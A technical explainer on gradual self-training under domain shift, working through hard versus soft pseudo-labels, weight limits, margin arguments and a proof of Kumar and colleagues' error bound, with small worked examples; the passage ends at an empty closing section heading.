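# Why self-training under gradual shift needs regularization and hard pseudo-labels

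## Retraining a classifier on its own labels while the data drift

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example, a scanned digit to a number from 0 to 9. It learns from examples labeled with their correct class and works best on inputs that resemble them. But many kinds of input change over time. Sensors age, road conditions change, and the neural signals that a brain–machine interface reads can shift within a day. Collecting new labels repeatedly is often too expensive, but new unlabeled inputs cost little.

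In self-training, a model labels new, unlabelled data and then continues training on those labels as if they were true. Gradual self-training repeats this on successive batches as the data change in many small steps. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) gave the first theoretical analysis of the method and showed that the model can become inaccurate even when every change is tiny, however large each batch is. The method's success in the paper depended on regularization, which limits the model's weights, and hard pseudo-labels, which record the predicted class without the model's confidence. With both, a classifier of yearbook portraits whose accuracy had fallen from 98% to 75% over several decades of photographs recovered to 84%.

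Splitting a large change into smaller steps makes each step easier, but it also adds chances for error, and there are no true labels along the way to correct them. The model can then fail in two ways. Retraining may leave the decision boundary where it was, so that the small changes add up until the data have moved past it. Or retraining may move the boundary to fit wrong labels, so that each new model starts from a worse position than the last.

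### The setting and the update

Each batch comes from a domain, a probability distribution over inputs and their labels. Kumar and colleagues number the domains $P_0, P_1, \dots, P_T$. The learner receives labelled examples from the source domain $P_0$, but only inputs from the intermediate domains $P_1$ to $P_{T-1}$ and the target domain $P_T$. The aim is high accuracy on the target, though accuracy on every domain matters if the model is in use throughout. There are two classes, $-1$ and $+1$, and their shares stay constant. The correct boundary may differ between domains, so an input that belongs to class $+1$ early on may belong to class $-1$ later. The intermediate batches matter because the unlabelled target data alone would not reveal such a change.

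For an input $x$, a model with parameters $\theta$ produces a score $M_\theta(x)$. The sign of the score is the predicted class and its size is the model's confidence. With $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from domain $P_t$, the update is

$$\theta_t=\arg\min_{\theta'}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(M_{\theta'}(x_i),\ \mathrm{sign}(M_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_i))\big)$$

where $\ell$ is a loss function, a measure of how badly a score fits a label. The old model $\theta_{t-1}$ is the teacher and the new model $\theta_t$ is the student. In full, the algorithm runs as follows.

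1. Train $\theta_0$ on the labelled source data.
2. Run the current model over the next unlabelled batch and record its label for each input.
3. If desired, leave out the inputs on which the model is least confident.
4. Train a new model on the batch with those labels, and let it replace the old one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to and including the target batch.

Gradual self-training uses the source labels only at step 1. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of ordinary self-training that keeps the true labels in the training set throughout and adds the model's own labels a portion at a time. The true labels can then counteract wrong ones. In the gradual version, the student trains only on its teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.

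Step 3 is a confidence threshold, which assumes that a model makes most of its mistakes near its boundary, where its scores are small. Amini and colleagues note that a high threshold keeps out wrong labels only if the model's confidence is reliable, and a model trained on few labels may be confident for bad reasons. Kumar and colleagues dropped the least confident 10% of each batch in their image experiments and found much the same results without the filter. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, use the same hard-label update and attribute the method's decline over many domains to wrong labels that survive the filter and compound. To reduce this, they label a small part of a batch, update the model, and then label the next part, while gradually shifting the weight of the training loss from the old domain to the new.

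The natural baselines for gradual self-training are an unchanged source model and one that self-trains directly on the target. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), the source digits are upright and the target digits are rotated by 60 degrees. Adaptation with a single intermediate batch was most accurate when that batch was rotated by about 30 degrees, and slightly less accurate and more variable when it was near either end. Adaptation with no intermediate batch did worse. Where real intermediate data are scarce, researchers now generate them. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) reviews this practice and the familiar concern over how label errors propagate down the chain.

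### Hard labels, soft labels and sharpening

A pseudo-label is a label that a model produces and that training uses as if it were true. The sign in the update above makes it a hard label: it names one class and discards the size of the score. A soft label keeps the teacher's probability. For two classes, the usual conversion is the sigmoid function $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, which turns a score of 2.2 into a probability of about 0.90 for class $+1$ and a score of 0.4 into about 0.60. The student then minimizes the log loss

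$$-\big[p\log p' + (1-p)\log(1-p')\big]$$

with $p$ the teacher's probability and $p'$ its own. Usage varies here. Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, count any such vector of class probabilities as a pseudo-label, with the hard label as a special case, and report that most methods choose hard ones.

Between the two lies sharpening, which moves a soft label towards certainty. Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *MixMatch*, use the common formula

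$$\mathrm{Sharpen}(p,\tau)_i=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau=1$ nothing changes. A label of (0.9, 0.1) becomes about (0.99, 0.01) at $\tau=0.5$, and as $\tau$ approaches 0 it becomes the hard label (1, 0). A temperature above 1 has the opposite effect: at $\tau=2$ the same label softens to (0.75, 0.25). Softening is standard in distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a large one. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) recommends a high temperature for the large model's outputs, together with a smaller loss term on the true labels where these are available.

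Hard labels discard the teacher's confidence. The student receives the same label whether the teacher was 51% or 99% confident, so it cannot tell which labels are more likely to be wrong. Theorists also differ on how much the choice between hard and soft labels matters. Kumar and colleagues call hard labels essential to their guarantee. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analyse the same update and treat hard labelling as a small modification of the loss function. Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, finds that soft labels do better in a regime of many small updates.

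Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, took a machine that learns from a teacher to detect an unknown pattern and replaced the teacher with the machine's own output. Unlike the taught machine, the untaught one does not converge to the best possible detector, but Scudder calculated that in any practical case it performs almost as well. The analysis assumed a fixed pattern, so the result does not cover drift. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, brought the idea and its present name to deep networks and argued that it amounts to entropy minimization. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, is high when a prediction is spread over several classes and zero when it is certain. Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), had proposed training on unlabelled data by minimizing it, with self-training as a special case. This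 pushes the decision boundary away from regions dense with data, which helps if the classes form separate clusters. Hard labels have this effect, unlike unsharpened soft labels, because they are more certain than the predictions they come from.

### Regularization, margin and two loss functions

Regularization is any limit or penalty that restricts how a model can fit its training labels. In ordinary supervised learning, it mainly keeps the model from memorizing a small training set. In gradual self-training, its role is geometric, which we can see in a linear model.

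A linear model has the score $M(x)=w\cdot x+b$, with a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$. Its decision boundary is the set of points with score 0, and an input lies at distance $|M(x)|/\lVert w\rVert$ from it, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of $w$. For a correctly classified example this distance is the margin. Now take a label $y$ of $-1$ or $+1$ and let $m=y\,M(x)$, which is positive when the prediction agrees with the label. The hinge loss is

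$$h(m)=\max(1-m,\,0)$$

The loss falls to zero only when $m$ reaches 1, so an example with no loss lies at least $1/\lVert w\rVert$ from the boundary in the input space. If training also enforces $\lVert w\rVert\le R$, every example with zero loss lies at least $1/R$ from the boundary. For $R=2$ this minimum distance is $1/2$, and a smaller $R$ increases it.

The limit keeps training from lowering the loss simply by scaling up $w$ and $b$. Without it, training could multiply both by a thousand, which would raise every correct $m$ past 1 without moving the boundary. A penalty on the length of $w$ has a similar effect. Training then minimizes the loss plus $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, where a larger $\lambda$ penalizes long weight vectors more. Among boundaries that separate the labelled groups without loss, the penalty favours the one with the shortest $w$, which has the widest margin. In neural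 networks this penalty is usually called weight decay. Other devices, such as switching off random units during training (dropout), also count as regularization. Training can have a similar effect with no added device, because the procedure itself favours some solutions over others. This is called implicit regularization, and how far it can replace the explicit kind is disputed. Lee used dropout but no weight penalty because performance was best without one, though that training included true labels in every round and the data did not drift.

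The hinge loss has a weakness when labels are unreliable. An example far on the correct side of the boundary but with a wrong pseudo-label may have $m=-9$ and so a loss of 10, as much as forty correctly classified examples with a loss of 0.25 each. One such mistake can drag the boundary a long way. The ramp loss caps the damage:

$$r(m)=\min(h(m),\,1)$$

No example can now contribute more than 1 to the loss. Kumar and colleagues needed this cap for their theorem. They add that the hinge loss tends to work better in practice because it is convex for linear models, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

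### What counts as a small shift

A margin is a distance in the input space, so it helps to measure drift in the same units. Kumar and colleagues use the Wasserstein-infinity distance between two distributions, the smallest $\rho$ for which one can turn the first into the second without moving any point farther than $\rho$. They compute it for each class separately and take the larger value. If every example of a class slides 0.1 to the right, the distance for that class is 0.1.

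The Wasserstein-infinity distance depends on the largest movement, even if few examples move. If all of a class's examples sit at one spot and 1% of them jump 5 units away, the distance is 5. By this standard, a stream that slowly swaps old examples for very different new ones is not shifting gradually, however small the share it swaps each day. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is the average movement, which is 0.05 for the same jump. He and colleagues use the whole family of such averaged distances, arguing that the worst-case version is uncommon in practice and can make a bound needlessly loose. Under their assumptions, the bound on the final error grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the 2020 bound grows exponentially.

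### Two senses of "self-correcting"

People who describe self-training as self-correcting may have either of two quite different things in mind.

One benefit of retraining is that it can restore the margin. After a small shift, the teacher may still label every example correctly even though one class now sits very close to the boundary. A regularized student trained on those labels puts its boundary back in the middle of the gap between the classes. The student's labels on the batch are the same as the teacher's, but the wider margin leaves room for the next shift. This retraining has to happen before any example crosses the teacher's boundary.

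The other is correcting wrong labels. For example, the teacher mislabels 6 examples in 100, and the student, trained on all 100 labels, gets only 2 wrong. This is a much stronger claim, because nothing in the labels shows which ones are wrong. The correction has to come from a limit on the shapes the student's boundary can take, the labels of similar examples nearby, or a gap between clusters. Scattered mistakes are easier to correct because a straight boundary cannot bend around each of them, but a classifier's mistakes under drift are seldom scattered. A linear teacher's errors all lie on the wrong side of one straight line, and a linear student can reproduce them by copying that line. The same question arises when people train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and hope it will not copy the weaker model's mistakes.

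The student may also make 12 mistakes where its teacher made 6. This is error amplification, and the process that causes it can also correct errors in other cases. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) gives an example from a two-class digit task, in which entropy minimization pushes predictions towards whichever side already holds most of the examples. Any gain in accuracy depends on the starting classifier being right more often than not. In that case, wrong predictions tend to flip to right, although some right ones also flip to wrong.

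Restoring the margin does not help once some of the pseudo-labels are wrong. The student centres its boundary between the two labelled groups whether or not the labels are correct, so it repeats those mistakes with a wide margin.

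## A two-step example: students that copy their teacher and one that moves

Two data points are enough to show which students recentre their boundary after a small shift and which keep their teacher's. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case, small enough to work through by hand, in which one fixed classifier stays correct throughout but most of the obvious methods end up misclassifying everything.

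### Two points and three batches

Each class has a single point in the plane. The positive point starts at (1, 1) and moves straight down, and the negative point is its reflection through the origin.

| Batch | Positive point | Negative point | Source model's score on the positive point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Middle | (1, 1/3) | (−1, −1/3) | 1/3 |
| Last | (1, −1/3) | (−1, 1/3) | −1/3 |

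The source model has weights $w=(0,1)$ and offset 0, so its score is the second coordinate and its boundary is the horizontal axis. It fits the source batch perfectly, with both points at distance 1 from the boundary, but it relies only on the coordinate that drifts. The weights $(1,0)$ use only the coordinate that never changes and classify all three batches correctly, again at distance 1. Each step moves each point by 2/3, less than the initial distance of 1, but two steps together move it farther than that.

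On the last batch, the source model, acting as teacher, labels the positive point −1 and the negative point +1. Self-training directly on that batch cannot correct these errors, because any student that fits the labels is also wrong on both points. The weights $(-1,0)$, for example, fit them with zero loss. No choice of loss or penalty helps, since the two wrong labels are consistent with each other.

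The example depends on a slightly unlucky source model. The widest-margin classifier for the source batch has weights along $(1,1)$ and would classify all three batches correctly without adaptation. Kumar and colleagues remark that a simple extension makes that classifier fail too. Two more steps of the same size are enough, because they move the positive point to $(1,-5/3)$, where its score is negative.

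### Hard labels without a limit on the weights

Gradual self-training first trains a student on the middle batch. The source model's scores there are 1/3 and −1/3, so both of its labels are correct, and any later error comes from the student.

The teacher has a hinge loss of 2/3 on each point because its scores are less than 1 in magnitude. A student can remove that loss without turning the boundary. The weights $(0,3)$ give scores of 1 and −1, so the loss is zero, but the boundary is still the horizontal axis. On the last batch, this student's scores are −1 and 1, and both have the wrong sign. The student also has zero loss on its own labels for that batch, so the final round of training has no loss to reduce.

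Kumar and colleagues prove that the same escape exists for any linear teacher $(w,b)$ and any finite batch in which no input has a score of exactly 0. The teacher agrees with all of its own hard labels, so $m$ is simply $|w\cdot x+b|$, and scaling up the weights and the offset raises it without moving the boundary. The proof only needs a large enough factor:

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{\min_{x}|w\cdot x+b|}$$

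or $\alpha=1$ if the smallest score is already at least 1 in size. Every $m$ is then at least 1 and the loss is zero. No student can do better than zero, so $(\alpha w,\alpha b)$ is a minimizer. It also assigns the same class as the teacher to every possible input, inside the batch or outside it.

The argument also works for the ramp loss, and it doesn't depend on the batch size. If the data come arbitrarily close to the boundary, no finite $\alpha$ makes the loss exactly zero, but a large enough $\alpha$ makes it as small as we like. A neural network with a linear last layer can reduce its loss in the same way, since scaling that layer scales every score.

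### Soft labels, sharpened or not

With soft labels, the student does not even need to rescale. The teacher's score of 1/3 on the middle batch becomes a probability of about 0.58 for class +1, and the student minimizes the log loss against it. For a fixed target $p$, the derivative of that loss with respect to the student's probability $p'$ is

$$-\frac{p}{p'}+\frac{1-p}{1-p'}$$

This is negative when $p'$ is below $p$, positive when it is above, and zero when they are equal, so the loss is smallest at $p' = p$. A loss with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The teacher matches its own probabilities on every input, so it minimizes the loss on each one and therefore the average loss. This holds for any teacher, any model family that contains it, and any amount of data.

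The gradient makes the point more concretely. For a linear student with weights $w'$ and offset $b'$, the gradient of the soft-label loss with respect to the weights is the average over the batch of

$$\big[\sigma(w'\cdot x+b')-\sigma(w\cdot x+b)\big]\,x$$

At the teacher's own weights the bracket is zero for each example separately. Training that begins there has no direction in which to move.

Limiting the length of the weights changes nothing, because the teacher already satisfies the limit. (A penalty added to the loss is different: it pulls on the weights even when the labels do not, and Takahashi's soft-label students depend on that pull.)

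Sharpening the labels by a finite amount, with no regularization, does not help either. For two classes, sharpening at temperature $\tau$ turns the label $\sigma(s)$ into $\sigma(\gamma s)$ with $\gamma=1/\tau$. The student $(\gamma w,\gamma b)$ matches these labels exactly, and it is just the teacher scaled by $\gamma$. With $\gamma=2$, the model in the example goes from $(0,1)$ to $(0,2)$ on the middle batch and to $(0,4)$ on the last. The boundary does not move, and the model becomes more confident in its wrong answers.

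### A limit on the weights and harder labels

Now require $\lVert w\rVert\le 1$, as Kumar and colleagues do in this example, and train on hard labels. The scaled copy $(0,3)$ is too long. For zero hinge loss on both points of the middle batch, a student needs

$$w_1+\tfrac13 w_2\ \ge\ 1+|b|$$

If the weights are a vector of length $r$ at angle $\varphi$ to the horizontal axis, the left side is about $1.054\,r\cos(\varphi-18.4^\circ)$, where $18.4^\circ$ is the direction of the positive point. Since $r$ is at most 1, the cosine must be at least 0.949, so $\varphi$ must lie between $0^\circ$ and about $37^\circ$. The teacher is at $90^\circ$, so any student that minimizes the loss has to turn by at least $53^\circ$.

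Every one of these students classifies the last batch correctly. Even in the worst case, $(0.8, 0.6)$ at the upper end of the range, the positive point of the last batch scores $0.8-0.2=0.6$. This conclusion needs no assumption about how training searches for a minimum, so it is much stronger than any we can draw about the unregularized student.

But the limit has to be small enough for the drift. If we raise it to 3, the student can again copy its teacher with weights $(0,3)$. Problems already begin at a limit of about 1.58, where the weights $(0.5,1.5)$ reach zero loss on the middle batch but give the positive point of the last batch a score of exactly 0. In the general guarantee, the permitted length of the weights also depends on the size of each step.

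This example doesn't need fully hard labels. Suppose the student's weight vector has length at most 1 and the labels are sharpened by $\gamma=2$. The student then has to score 2/3 on the positive point of the middle batch. The teacher's rescaled copy $(0,2)$ would do so but is too long, and the permitted weight vectors run from about $(0.36,0.94)$ to $(0.85,-0.53)$. All of them classify the last batch correctly, but the first only barely does. By the same calculation, any factor above about 1.9 is enough. So the length limit and moderate sharpening together force the boundary to turn here, though neither does alone.

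### Which solution training reaches

In the two copying results, Kumar and colleagues show that a student identical to its teacher, or a scaled copy of it, is among the minimizers of the loss, but they do not show that training produces such a student. On the middle batch, every weight vector in a certain region has zero hinge loss, and $(0,3)$ is just one of them.

The student that training produces depends partly on its starting weights. In the algorithm that Kumar and colleagues ran, one model continues training from batch to batch, so the student starts at its teacher's weights. With soft labels, the gradient at those weights is zero for every example, so neither larger steps nor a different order of examples will move the student. Only something outside the soft-label loss, such as a penalty or the noise from dropout, can move it.

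A soft-label student that starts with different weights from its teacher behaves differently, at least in this tiny case. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) studied a linear student that starts from zero weights and learns from a linear teacher's soft labels by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With at least as many examples as input dimensions, the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly. With fewer, it recovers only their projection onto the directions that the data span. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends this to any starting point. The student's final weights are its starting weights plus the projection of its gap from the teacher onto those directions. A student that starts with the teacher's weights has no gap, so its weights don't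 change.

The two points of the middle batch lie on one line through the origin, so a student that starts from zero can only move along $(1,1/3)$. It ends at $(0.3,0.1)$ and classifies the last batch correctly, but only because the middle batch has too little data to identify the teacher. With a third point off that line, the student would copy the teacher, $(0,1)$, and fail on the last batch. In realistic batches the copy is usually a linear student's only minimizer, so copying is a more serious problem for soft labels than the example suggests. Deep students copy less exactly. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that they often fail to match the teacher even on the training inputs and with ample capacity, because optimization stops short. This helps little if the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher.

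Hard labels leave the student more room to move away from its teacher. Suppose the student starts at $(0,1)$ and follows gradient descent on the hinge loss, with small steps and no regularization. Each point with $m$ below 1 pushes the weights in the direction of the point times its label, which is $(1,1/3)$ for both points. The weights move in that direction until the scores reach 1 and −1, at $(0.6,1.2)$. The positive point of the last batch then scores $0.6-0.4=0.2$. The student therefore classifies the last batch correctly with no limit on its weights, but the point lies only 0.15 from the boundary, compared with at least 0.6 for any student that obeys the limit. One more round, on the last batch, moves the weights to $(1.32,0.96)$, an angle of $36^\circ$.

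The student stops at $(0.6,1.2)$, the closest weight vector to the teacher among those that give zero hinge loss on the middle batch with no offset. A student that moves only as far as it must will keep much of its teacher's boundary. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, found the same projection in a related setting. Their classifier learns a sequence of correctly labelled batches under a penalty for moving away from its previous weights. As that penalty becomes very weak, each round amounts to moving to the nearest weights that fit the new batch with every $m$ at least 1.

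How much it keeps depends on the length of the teacher's weights. Every source model $(0,c)$ with $c\ge 1$ has the same boundary and the same zero hinge loss on the source batch. But for $c$ above 4/3 the hinge student stops too early, and for $c$ of 3 or more it never moves, because the middle batch already has zero loss. The last column below gives the number of gradient steps a logistic-loss student needs, at a learning rate of 0.1, to turn the boundary far enough to classify the last batch correctly. The logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ is the log loss with hard labels.

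| Source weights | Hinge student after the middle batch | Hinge student on the last batch | Steps the logistic student needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0.6, 1.2) | correct | about 10 |
| (0, 2) | (0.3, 2.1) | wrong | about 30 |
| (0, 5) | (0, 5) | wrong | about 350 |
| (0, 10) | (0, 10) | wrong | about 16,000 |
| (0, 20) | (0, 20) | wrong | about 29 million |

The logistic student always ends up pointing in the widest-margin direction, which is an instance of a general result. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that if some linear classifier separates the labelled groups, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the weights towards that direction from any starting point, with any sufficiently small step size and no penalty. The logistic loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. As they grow, the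 loss on points far from the boundary shrinks exponentially faster than the loss on the closest points, until the closest points, which determine the widest margin, supply almost the whole gradient. The starting weights have less and less influence on the direction because their contribution stays the same size while the total grows.

The condition that the labels be separable always holds in self-training with a linear model, because the teacher's own boundary separates its hard labels. A linear student that trains on them for long enough with the logistic loss therefore arrives at the widest-margin boundary, which is the one explicit regularization is meant to produce. In the example this is the $18.4^\circ$ direction, the centre of the range that the limit on the weights allowed. Kumar and colleagues' claim that an unregularized model has no incentive to change is correct for the hinge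 and ramp losses as objectives, but it does not apply to this kind of training.

Training for "long enough" can take a very long time. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, while the distance from the widest-margin direction falls only in proportion to $1/\log t$, so the boundary may have barely turned by the time the training loss looks negligible. They also trained an image network without regularization on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Its validation error fell from 12.4% after 50 epochs (passes through the data) to 8.9% after 4,000, although its training error was already down to 4% by epoch 50. Kumar and colleagues trained their image networks for only 10 or 20 epochs per round. The table also shows that the training time a student needs grows exponentially with the length of the teacher's weights. Unregularized logistic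 training makes those weights longer, so the longer a source model trains without a penalty, the longer its students take to move.

Stopping early is often a good substitute for a penalty in ordinary training. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) bound how far an early-stopped classifier can be from one trained with a penalty on squared weight length. They also find that the early-stopped classifier predicts probabilities far better than one trained to convergence. But a gradual self-training student starts from its teacher, so stopping early leaves it near the teacher's boundary. Evron and colleagues make the related observation that early stopping and a weak penalty lead to the same solutions for a single batch, but not for a sequence of batches.

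Revisiting the same batches would help. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (2025) proves that unregularized gradient descent, cycling through several batches that one classifier can separate, tends to the widest-margin solution for all of them combined. With true labels, that solution for our three batches is $(1,0)$, which ignores the drifting coordinate. Gradual self-training visits each batch once and has only its own pseudo-labels, so it has no such guarantee.

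Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent reaches the widest margin for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of $m$, but not for losses with heavier tails. The hinge loss has no tail because it reaches exactly zero, so the final weights of the hinge students in the table depend on their starting weights.

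The answer also depends on the optimizer. Adam, a widely used optimizer for neural networks, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient plus a small constant $\epsilon$. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) found that for small $\epsilon$ and shrinking step sizes, Adam first approaches the direction with the widest margin relative to the largest single weight, instead of the length of the weight vector. It approaches the ordinary widest margin only much later, after a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$ or faster, and $\epsilon$ is usually $10^{-8}$. In the example, Adam first approaches the direction $(1,1)$, which also classifies the last batch correctly but puts its points 0.47 from the boundary, compared with 0.84 for the ordinary widest margin. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*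 (2025) shows that Adam can favor yet another margin when each step uses one example instead of the full batch.

In deeper models, the final direction can even depend on the starting point. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, analysed Adam on networks with several linear layers. With a constant learning rate and more than two layers, no fixed measure of margin describes where training ends up. On data sets of only two points, they could change the final direction by changing only the initial weights. In self-training the initial weights are the teacher's, so an old boundary could survive any amount of further training.

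Finally, self-training needs a gap between the classes to work. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020) compares two versions of a simple two-class problem. When there is no gap between the classes, the best student on the pseudo-labels is a scaled copy of its teacher and makes identical predictions, even with unlimited data. When there is a gap, the student improves on the teacher, and it improves more as the gap widens. The two isolated points in our example are clearly separated, which favors unregularized students.

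Kumar and colleagues considered whether implicit regularization might be enough for neural networks. With dropout and batch normalization (which rescales a layer's outputs) switched off, their networks did slightly better than the unchanged source model but far worse than with both switched on.

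## Why a margin lets labels survive a small shift

In the two-point example, the source model labelled both points of the middle batch correctly, and the limit on the weights then forced its student to turn. Kumar and colleagues generalize this to source models with some errors, slightly overlapping classes and finite batches. Their theorem bounds how much loss one round of hard-label self-training can add when the data have moved by less than the margin.

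### What the theorem assumes

The models are linear, with scores $w\cdot x+b$, weights of length at most $R$ and any offset, and training minimizes the ramp loss. Write $L(\theta,P)$ for the average ramp loss of model $\theta$ on domain $P$, measured against the true labels. An example on the wrong side of the boundary has a ramp loss of 1, so $L$ is never below the error rate. The teacher $\theta$ has a known loss on $P$, and the student $\theta'$ trains on $n$ unlabelled examples from the next domain, $Q$. The theorem needs four conditions:

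- No example of either class moves farther than $\rho$ between $P$ and $Q$, and $\rho$ is less than $1/R$.
- Each class makes up the same share of $Q$ as of $P$.
- Some permitted model has a low loss $\alpha^*$ on $Q$. It can be a different model at every step.
- The inputs have an average squared length of at most $B^2$.

A model with zero loss keeps every example at least $1/R$ from its boundary, so the condition on $\rho$ means that one shift cannot use up the whole margin. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

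$$L(\theta',Q)\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L(\theta,P)+\alpha^*+\frac{4BR+\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}$$

When $R=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, each shift can use up half the margin, and the factor in front of the old loss is 4. Suppose also that a perfect model exists for $Q$ and unlabelled data are unlimited. If the teacher's loss on $P$ is 1%, the student's loss on $Q$ is then at most 4%, and if the teacher's loss is zero, the student's is too.

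### The proof

The proof first shows that few examples lie near the teacher's boundary. Recall that $m$ is the score times the true label. Any example with $m\le\rho R$ has a ramp loss of at least $1-\rho R$, so if a share $s$ of the examples were in that range, the average loss would be at least $(1-\rho R)\,s$. Hence

$$s\ \le\ \frac{L(\theta,P)}{1-\rho R}$$

With the numbers above, $s$ is at most 2%. The other 98% lie on the correct side, more than $\rho$ away from the boundary.

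Moving an example by at most $\rho$ changes its score by at most $\lVert w\rVert\rho\le R\rho$, so an example that started with $m>\rho R$ still has a score of the right sign. The teacher therefore mislabels at most 2% of the new domain. This bound relies on the class shares staying fixed, because if the teacher made all its mistakes on one class and that class became more common, its error would rise even if no example moved.

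Finally, the student trains on these labels. Let $\theta^*$ be the permitted model with loss $\alpha^*$ on $Q$. Its loss on the teacher's labels is at most $\alpha^*+2\%$, because the teacher's labels differ from the true ones on at most 2% of the examples and the loss on each example is at most 1. The student minimizes the loss on the teacher's labels, so its loss on them is also at most $\alpha^*+2\%$. Switching back to the true labels can add another 2 percentage points, for a total of at most $\alpha^*+4\%$. The factor of 2 in the theorem comes from changing labels twice. The last term of the bound accounts for the student training on $n$ examples instead of the whole domain.

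The argument assumes that training finds the lowest ramp loss, which is not guaranteed in practice because the ramp loss is not convex.

*ADAPT* (2025), which adapts malware detectors with pseudo-labels, applies the middle step to each class separately, with a larger shift for malware than for harmless programs. With $R=1$, a shift of 0.6 multiplies the loss by up to 2.5, and a shift of 0.1 by up to only 1.1. *ADAPT* uses this difference to explain why detectors under drift miss malware more often than they raise false alarms. The explanation is plausible, but a higher upper bound on one error rate does not prove that the rate itself is higher.

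### How the student rebuilds the margin

The teacher may have lost most of its margin after the shift, and unless retraining restores it, the theorem does not cover a second shift. This is the reason to retrain, even though the bound on the student's loss (4%) is higher than the bound on the teacher's error after the shift (2%).

A one-dimensional example shows how retraining restores the margin. Negative examples start at $-1$ and positive ones at $1$, and both classes move 0.5 to the right at each step. The teacher has weight 1 and offset 0, and the weight limit is $R=1$. After one step the classes are at $-0.5$ and $1.5$. The teacher still labels everything correctly, but its average ramp loss has risen from 0 to 0.25 because the negative examples now have $m=0.5$. The only permitted student with zero loss on the teacher's labels has weight 1 and offset $-0.5$, which puts its boundary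 at 0.5, midway between the classes. Both classes therefore have a margin of 1 again before the next shift, and retraining at every step keeps the labels correct for as long as the shift continues. A model that is never retrained misclassifies the whole negative class after three steps.

Without the limit, the student could fit the labels by doubling its weight, much as in the two-point example, and leave the boundary at 0.

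Soft labels would leave the boundary there even with the limit. The teacher's probability of class $+1$ for the negative examples was 0.27 before the shift and is 0.38 after it. A student that matches 0.38 reproduces the smaller margin along with the label. The hard label is $-1$ in both cases, and the ramp loss still reaches zero only when the score is $-1$ or lower. In the theorem's setting, hard labels help because they discard the teacher's drop in confidence, which the student should not copy.

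The proof also needs hard labels because it counts the examples on which the teacher's labels differ from the true ones. A soft label differs a little from the truth on every example. One can treat it as a random hard label drawn with the teacher's probability, but then an example with $m=1$, which has no ramp loss, would get the wrong label 27% of the time. If all examples were like this, the last step of the proof would give a bound of 54% even without drift. So this proof cannot be adapted to soft labels, although that does not show that soft labels fail.

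The limit has a cost too. The table gives the factor for a shift of 0.5 and several values of $R$.

| Limit $R$ | Gap between classes needed for zero loss | Factor on the old loss | Bound from a loss of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4% |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 8 | 8% |
| 1.9 | 1.05 | 40 | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | none | none |

A tighter limit $R$ gives a smaller factor but needs a wider gap between the classes. The classes in the sliding example are 2 apart, so with $R=0.5$ every permitted model has an average loss of at least 0.5, and $\alpha^*$ alone makes the bound useless. The best limit is the tightest one that still lets some model fit each domain well.

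### Why unlimited data do not replace the limit

The last term of the theorem grows with $R$ and shrinks as $n$ grows, which reflects the usual reason for limiting the weights, a shortage of examples. With $B=R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 6.7% for 10,000 examples and 1% for about 450,000. With unlimited data the term disappears, and if the labels were true, the limit would be mostly unnecessary too, because the labels would show where the boundary should be.

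But $R$ also appears in the factor $2/(1-\rho R)$, which does not depend on $n$. Pseudo-labels carry no information about the right boundary beyond what the teacher already had. In the sliding example, the old boundary would perfectly fit the labels of a million more examples at $-0.5$ and $1.5$, so those examples would not favor the middle of the gap over any other place in it. Very long training on the logistic loss can move the boundary toward the middle, as Soudry and colleagues proved.

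### What happens over many steps

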